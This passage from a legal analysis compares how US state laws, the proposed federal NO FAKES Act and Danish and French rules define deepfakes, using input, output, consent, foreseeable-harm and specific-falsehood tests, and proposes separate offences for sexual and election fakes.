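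Other states base their definitions on the source pictures. Iowa and Virginia cover a sexual image if someone used the victim's own picture to create or modify it. New York covers an image that someone realistically altered using pictures of another person or computer-generated pictures. Vermont combines the two rules.

New York had no such law when Patrick Carey put the faces of more than a dozen women, some of them former classmates, onto pornographic videos between 2019 and 2021. Prosecutors could charge him over the images only after they found one of an underage victim. The state's current wording fits what he did, because the bodies in the videos belonged to other people. It fits less well if someone assembles a fake entirely from the victim's own photographs, or generates one from a written prompt without altering any existing image.

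Virginia's rule is also hard to apply to images made from text prompts. In January 2024 sexual fakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, and people traced them to a Microsoft tool that makes pictures from text, so users did not need to supply a photograph of her. A prosecutor using Virginia's wording would have to show that pictures of her were in the training data, and then persuade a court that training a model on them counts as using them to create each image it later produces. The company that trained the model would hold most of the evidence.

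Mohlin predicts a further difficulty, that a future model might draw a recognisable woman without ever having processed a picture of her. Researchers have proposed generators that can draw things absent from their training data, such as a species of bird, using a description and what they learned about similar things. Doing this for an ordinary person may be a long way off, because a face is hard to describe in words. A forger can already get round the rule more simply by starting with photographs of a lookalike.

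### What the finished image depicts

Florida's law applies regardless of the tool or the source. It covers an altered image that shows an identifiable person with someone else's or computer-generated nude body parts, or in sexual conduct that the person did not engage in. Lawyers call this an output-based definition. Mohlin recommends it because it would still work if people could someday generate pictures from their brain waves. Victims also don't have to find out how the image was made, which they often cannot do.

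The approach still depends partly on realism. Mohlin's own model definition covers media that "appears to realistically depict" one of the three things on Florida's list. Mohlin wants "realistically" to exclude cartoons, without requiring that anyone believe the image or be unable to tell it from a photograph, but a court could easily read more into the word. Minnesota's law has almost the same list as Florida's, and Mohlin counts it as output-based, but its definition also requires an image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. An image that matches the list can therefore fall outside Minnesota's law if its label would keep a reasonable person from believing it.

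A legislature could prevent this by defining "realistic" as photographic in style, and by adding that a label or an impossible setting does not make an image unrealistic. The definition would then exclude drawings, paintings and obvious animation, however good generators became. A lifelike sexual image made as political satire would still fall under it, so the law would need a separate exception if legislators wanted to protect such images.

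Lists work well for sexual images because a few kinds of picture cause most of the harm. No similar list would work for election fakes in general. A law covering any depiction of a candidate doing or saying something that never happened would include most satire, and narrowing it to serious fakes would make it depend again on what viewers believe. A legislature could instead list a few kinds of fake announcement that are especially damaging just before a vote, such as a candidate withdrawing or an official closing a polling station. That law would be easier to apply, but it would not cover the fake video of the mayor closing the city's hospital.

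### Consent to the use of a face or voice

Rothman (2026) argues in *Reframing Deepfakes* that regulators should ask separately whether the person shown authorised a fake and whether the fake deceives the public into taking it for a real recording. A fake can be objectionable on either ground alone. Realism tests address the second question, but several recent laws address only the first.

Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, liability for circulating a replica of someone's voice or likeness depends on whether that person authorised it, not on whether it fools anyone. The act took effect in July 2024 and exempts satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. New York's law on replicas of dead performers covered only uses "likely to deceive the public" until December 2025, when legislators deleted that condition.

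Congress is considering a national version, the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of their own voice or likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. Either that person did not actually perform or appear in the work, or someone materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance. The bill contains no reference to what a viewer believes, so a label would not take a replica outside the definition.

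An individual who shares a replica would be liable only if they knew it was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. This protects someone who reposts a fake in the honest belief that it is real.

The exceptions limit which replicas are prohibited, much as a realism test does elsewhere. They cover replicas used in genuine news reports and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", if the use is consistent with the public interest. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, but not where the replica creates a false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

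The mayor could therefore use the bill against an opponent's hospital video without proving that any voter believed it. She could probably also use it against an unlabelled re-enactment of an announcement she really made, unless the re-enactment was part of a news report. Christopher Kohls's imitation of Kamala Harris's voice would also be a digital replica, and he would have to rely on the exception for satire. He might face some of the same uncertainty as the publishers of the Montana mailers, because a court would have to decide whether his satire was "bona fide".

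This is the NO FAKES Act's fourth appearance in about three years, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Manatt. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026. A few senators raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a vote of the full Senate, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on 24 June, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the bill would also block future state laws on digital replicas. That would leave states less room to try other definitions.

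Treating a likeness as property has the practical advantage of avoiding Section 230, the federal law that defeated California's rules for online platforms. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, and the version of the bill introduced in May would have counted as intellectual property law for this purpose. A platform that ignored a valid notice could therefore be liable.

Denmark is using copyright law for a similar reason. Under its draft, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent. Performers would also get a right against imitations of their performances, and this right would last until 50 years after their death (Teilmann-Lock, 2025, *Copyright extension*). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the law would give people a legal basis for reporting such imitations to platforms under the EU's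 Digital Services Act, which already has procedures for removing illegal content.

*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, describes a Danish draft that exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of society or those in power. The exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation" and that the clause could create uncertainty for satirists. A member of parliament put this objection to the minister in a question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. The objection is serious because the clause makes deception relevant again in a law based on consent, and the more lifelike a satirical clip is,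 the easier it will be to call it misinformation.

Another question, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who thinks Denmark chose the wrong legal framework. Copyright traditionally helps people share and license creative work, but this law is meant to stop people from sharing imitations.

The government first planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, then on 1 July. It introduced a new bill only in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the new year. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

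Consent-based definitions should remain effective longer than definitions that depend on what viewers believe, because a person's refusal has the same effect however sceptical viewers become. The words "realistic" and "highly realistic" would exclude less as generators improved, but they would still exclude drawings. The main weakness of consent-based definitions is that consent has nothing to do with truth. A candidate can authorise a fake of herself comforting flood victims in a town she never visited, and voters may believe it. Rothman complains that much recent legislation pays too little attention to deceptive fakes, and that some of it legitimises them and gives people reasons to make them.

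A consent rule can also give politicians a veto over how others depict them. An actress who objects to a fake advertisement is protecting her work and her privacy, but a governor who objects to a lifelike picture of himself holding a foolish sign may only be protecting himself from ridicule. Whether he could block the picture would depend on how narrowly a court read the exception for satire.

### Harm the maker could foresee

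A proposal in the *Michigan Law Review* would apply the reasonable-person test to the maker instead of the viewer. A court would ask what harm a reasonable person in the maker's position would have expected, and would not need to determine what a viewer believed. One possible wording would make people liable for publishing synthetic media of a real person if a reasonable publisher would have foreseen serious harm to that person or to the public.

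This definition would cover some cases that a realism test misses. The title "PARODY" may keep a strategist's hoax outside Minnesota's definition, but a jury could still find it foreseeable that supporters would repost the hoax without the title and mislead voters. A jury could also find that a student who posts a labelled fake nude of a classmate should have expected to humiliate her. The maker's plans and audience would matter more than the quality of the picture, so publishers of hoaxes would not benefit if viewers became more sceptical.

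The proposal would be hard to defend in an American court, because a publisher who fails to foresee what a reasonable one would have foreseen is only negligent. Rothman suggests that legislators may have required intent to deceive because they feared that a negligence standard would violate the First Amendment, especially in criminal cases. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a person convicted of making threats must at least have been reckless about how others would take them. A legislature could meet this concern by requiring that the publisher recognised the risk and ignored it. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the publisher was thinking, which is difficult.

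Changing the mental state that the law requires would not settle what counts as harm. When the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, it called the law's standard of "reasonably likely" harm speculative and contrasted it with the concrete injuries that defamation law remedies. A standard of foreseeable harm is open to the same criticism. If harm includes losing votes, any effective satirist will foresee it. Under a narrower definition that covers only humiliation, fraud or a lost chance to vote, the list of harms decides most cases, and asking what a reasonable maker would have foreseen changes few outcomes.

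The test could also become stricter for satirists as generators improve. Someone who posts a lifelike joke in 2026 can foresee that strangers will copy it without its caption and that some will believe it. If that counts as a foreseeable risk, nearly all lifelike satire carries one. A court would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable given the value of the joke, which satirists would find hard to predict.

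### A specific lie or a proven injury

When Judge Mendez ruled against California, he suggested that the state could ban lies about when and where to vote, or leave candidates to sue for defamation. Neither approach needs a definition of a deepfake. A recorded message with the wrong polling date is false whether a person or a voice clone reads it, so better generators would not change what either law covers.

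In August 2026 an appeals court ruling, the Eighth Circuit's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, made the first approach look less secure. The case concerned a state law that forbids people to spread information in any medium within 60 days of an election if they know it is materially false and intend it to "impede or prevent another person from exercising the right to vote".

The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to tell people that felons who had left prison but were still under state supervision could not vote. A state statute allows them to vote, but the Alliance believes the state constitution does not. After the Alliance sued to challenge the election law, Anoka County asked for damages and an order barring the group from breaking the law.

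Minnesota argued that the First Amendment protects opinions about who should be able to vote, but not false statements about who is eligible. Judge David Stras, writing for the court, rejected that distinction. He held that false statements about voting, unlike fraud and defamation, are not a traditional category of unprotected speech. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, whereas this law required only that the speaker intended to keep someone from voting. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, the court applied strict scrutiny.

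The law failed for several reasons. Minnesota had the names and contact details of every felon under supervision, so it could have told them their rights directly. Anyone who claimed an injury could sue, which encouraged political opponents to bring abusive cases. The law also banned lies that kept eligible people from voting but not lies that encouraged ineligible people to vote, so an advertisement telling 16-year-olds that they could vote would have been legal.

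The court also objected to the power to stop speech in advance. A judge could issue an order if there was a "reasonable basis" to believe someone intended to break the law, and the order could last until the election ended. Stras called this "a prior restraint of the worst kind". However, the court did not find the law vague, and held that people of ordinary intelligence could understand words such as "impede".

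The Eighth Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction for the Alliance and its members but did not strike down the whole law. The facts were unusually favourable to the challengers because the parties disagreed about a real legal question, whereas the date of an election is not open to reasonable disagreement. Officials also could not contact everyone who had heard a cloned voice announce the wrong date, while Minnesota could contact felons under supervision.

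Much of the reasoning would still apply to that cloned voice. A ban on false polling dates would face strict scrutiny in the Eighth Circuit, and it would count as a fraud law only if it required proof that a voter relied on the lie. A state would do better to limit the ban to the time, place and method of voting, cover lies in both directions, and let only public officials enforce it. It could require proof that someone missed the vote, but officials could then act only after the damage was done. An order before election day could prevent the damage, but the court's objections to prior restraints would make one hard to get.

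Defamation law has a firmer constitutional basis, partly because the plaintiff must prove so much. It also has something like a realism test, since a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably take it as fact. This test works fairly well for a fake confession, but it leaves little remedy for a clearly labeled sexual image, because viewers who read the label will not think the image records anything the person did.

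### Four cases

The table shows which of four examples each definition would cover if a legislature used it by itself for every kind of deepfake, leaving aside state of mind and the date of the election. The first example is the opponent's unlabelled video of the mayor closing the hospital. The second is a photorealistic nude of a former colleague with "AI-generated" printed across it. The third is an unlabelled satirical video in which the mayor auctions off the hospital's beds on its front steps. The fourth is a real photograph of the mayor that her office has brightened.

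| Definition | Unlabelled election fake | Labelled sexual fake | Lifelike satire | Routine photo edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: any software, as in Indiana | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Input: the person's own picture, as in Virginia | Covered if made from her pictures; arguable if made from a prompt | Same | Same | Covered |
| Output: a list of sexual depictions, as in Florida | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
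| Likeness: no consent, as in the NO FAKES bill | Covered | Covered | Exempt if a court accepts it as genuine satire | Not covered |
| Foreseeable harm | Covered | Covered | Depends on what counts as harm | Not covered |
| Specific falsehood: voting details or defamation | Only if the mayor proves defamation | Probably not covered | Not covered if viewers would not take it as fact | Not covered |

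Definitions based on technique and input work poorly because how someone made a picture has little to do with whether it hurts anyone. Florida's list covers the sexual image well but was never meant to cover the others. The definitions based on consent and foreseeable harm come closest to the results most people would want, so they are the best candidates for a single definition.

A definition based on consent does better in the table than it would in practice, because the three fakes there all show a real person who did not agree to them. It would not cover a false video of a candidate's good deeds that she authorised herself, or a generated video of ballot boxes burning in a warehouse that shows nobody recognisable, although the warehouse video could do more damage to an election than the hospital video. A definition based on foreseeable harm could cover both, but a jury would have to decide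 which political effects count as harm.

A more basic obstacle is that one definition cannot serve both laws against deception and laws protecting dignity, because they should treat the same facts differently. A law against deception should consider whether a fake is clearly labeled, while a law protecting dignity should ignore the label. Accuracy also matters only to the first kind of law. An accurate re-enactment of the mayor's announcement misleads nobody about what she decided, but a sexual fake is no less degrading if the person once did what it shows.

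The NO FAKES bill has one definition of a digital replica and deals with this problem through its exceptions. A documentary loses its exception if it creates a false impression of authenticity, and a sexually explicit work loses all the exceptions whether or not it deceives anyone. In effect, the bill has separate rules for deception and dignity.

Alabama and California use nearly the same realism test in their election and sexual-image laws. Mohlin criticises this copying and thinks the test belongs only in election law. France's approach is more promising. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, French criminal law covers generated content that shows a person's image or words without consent, unless it is obviously artificial or expressly labelled as such. A label can therefore make a non-sexual fake lawful, but France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes.

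An American legislature could likewise write two offences with the same opening clause, covering media that shows a recognisable person, whatever tool was used to make it. The sexual offence would add a list like Florida's, require a photographic style and a lack of consent, and rule out labels as a defence. The election offence would require that the event be false, that a reasonable viewer of the version the defendant published would believe it, and that the defendant meant to deceive. Fakes that show no recognisable person, such as the burning ballot boxes, would need a separate rule. The election offence would still be harder to enforce if people stopped trusting video, because it depends on what a reasonable viewer believes, but victims of sexual fakes would no longer face that problem.
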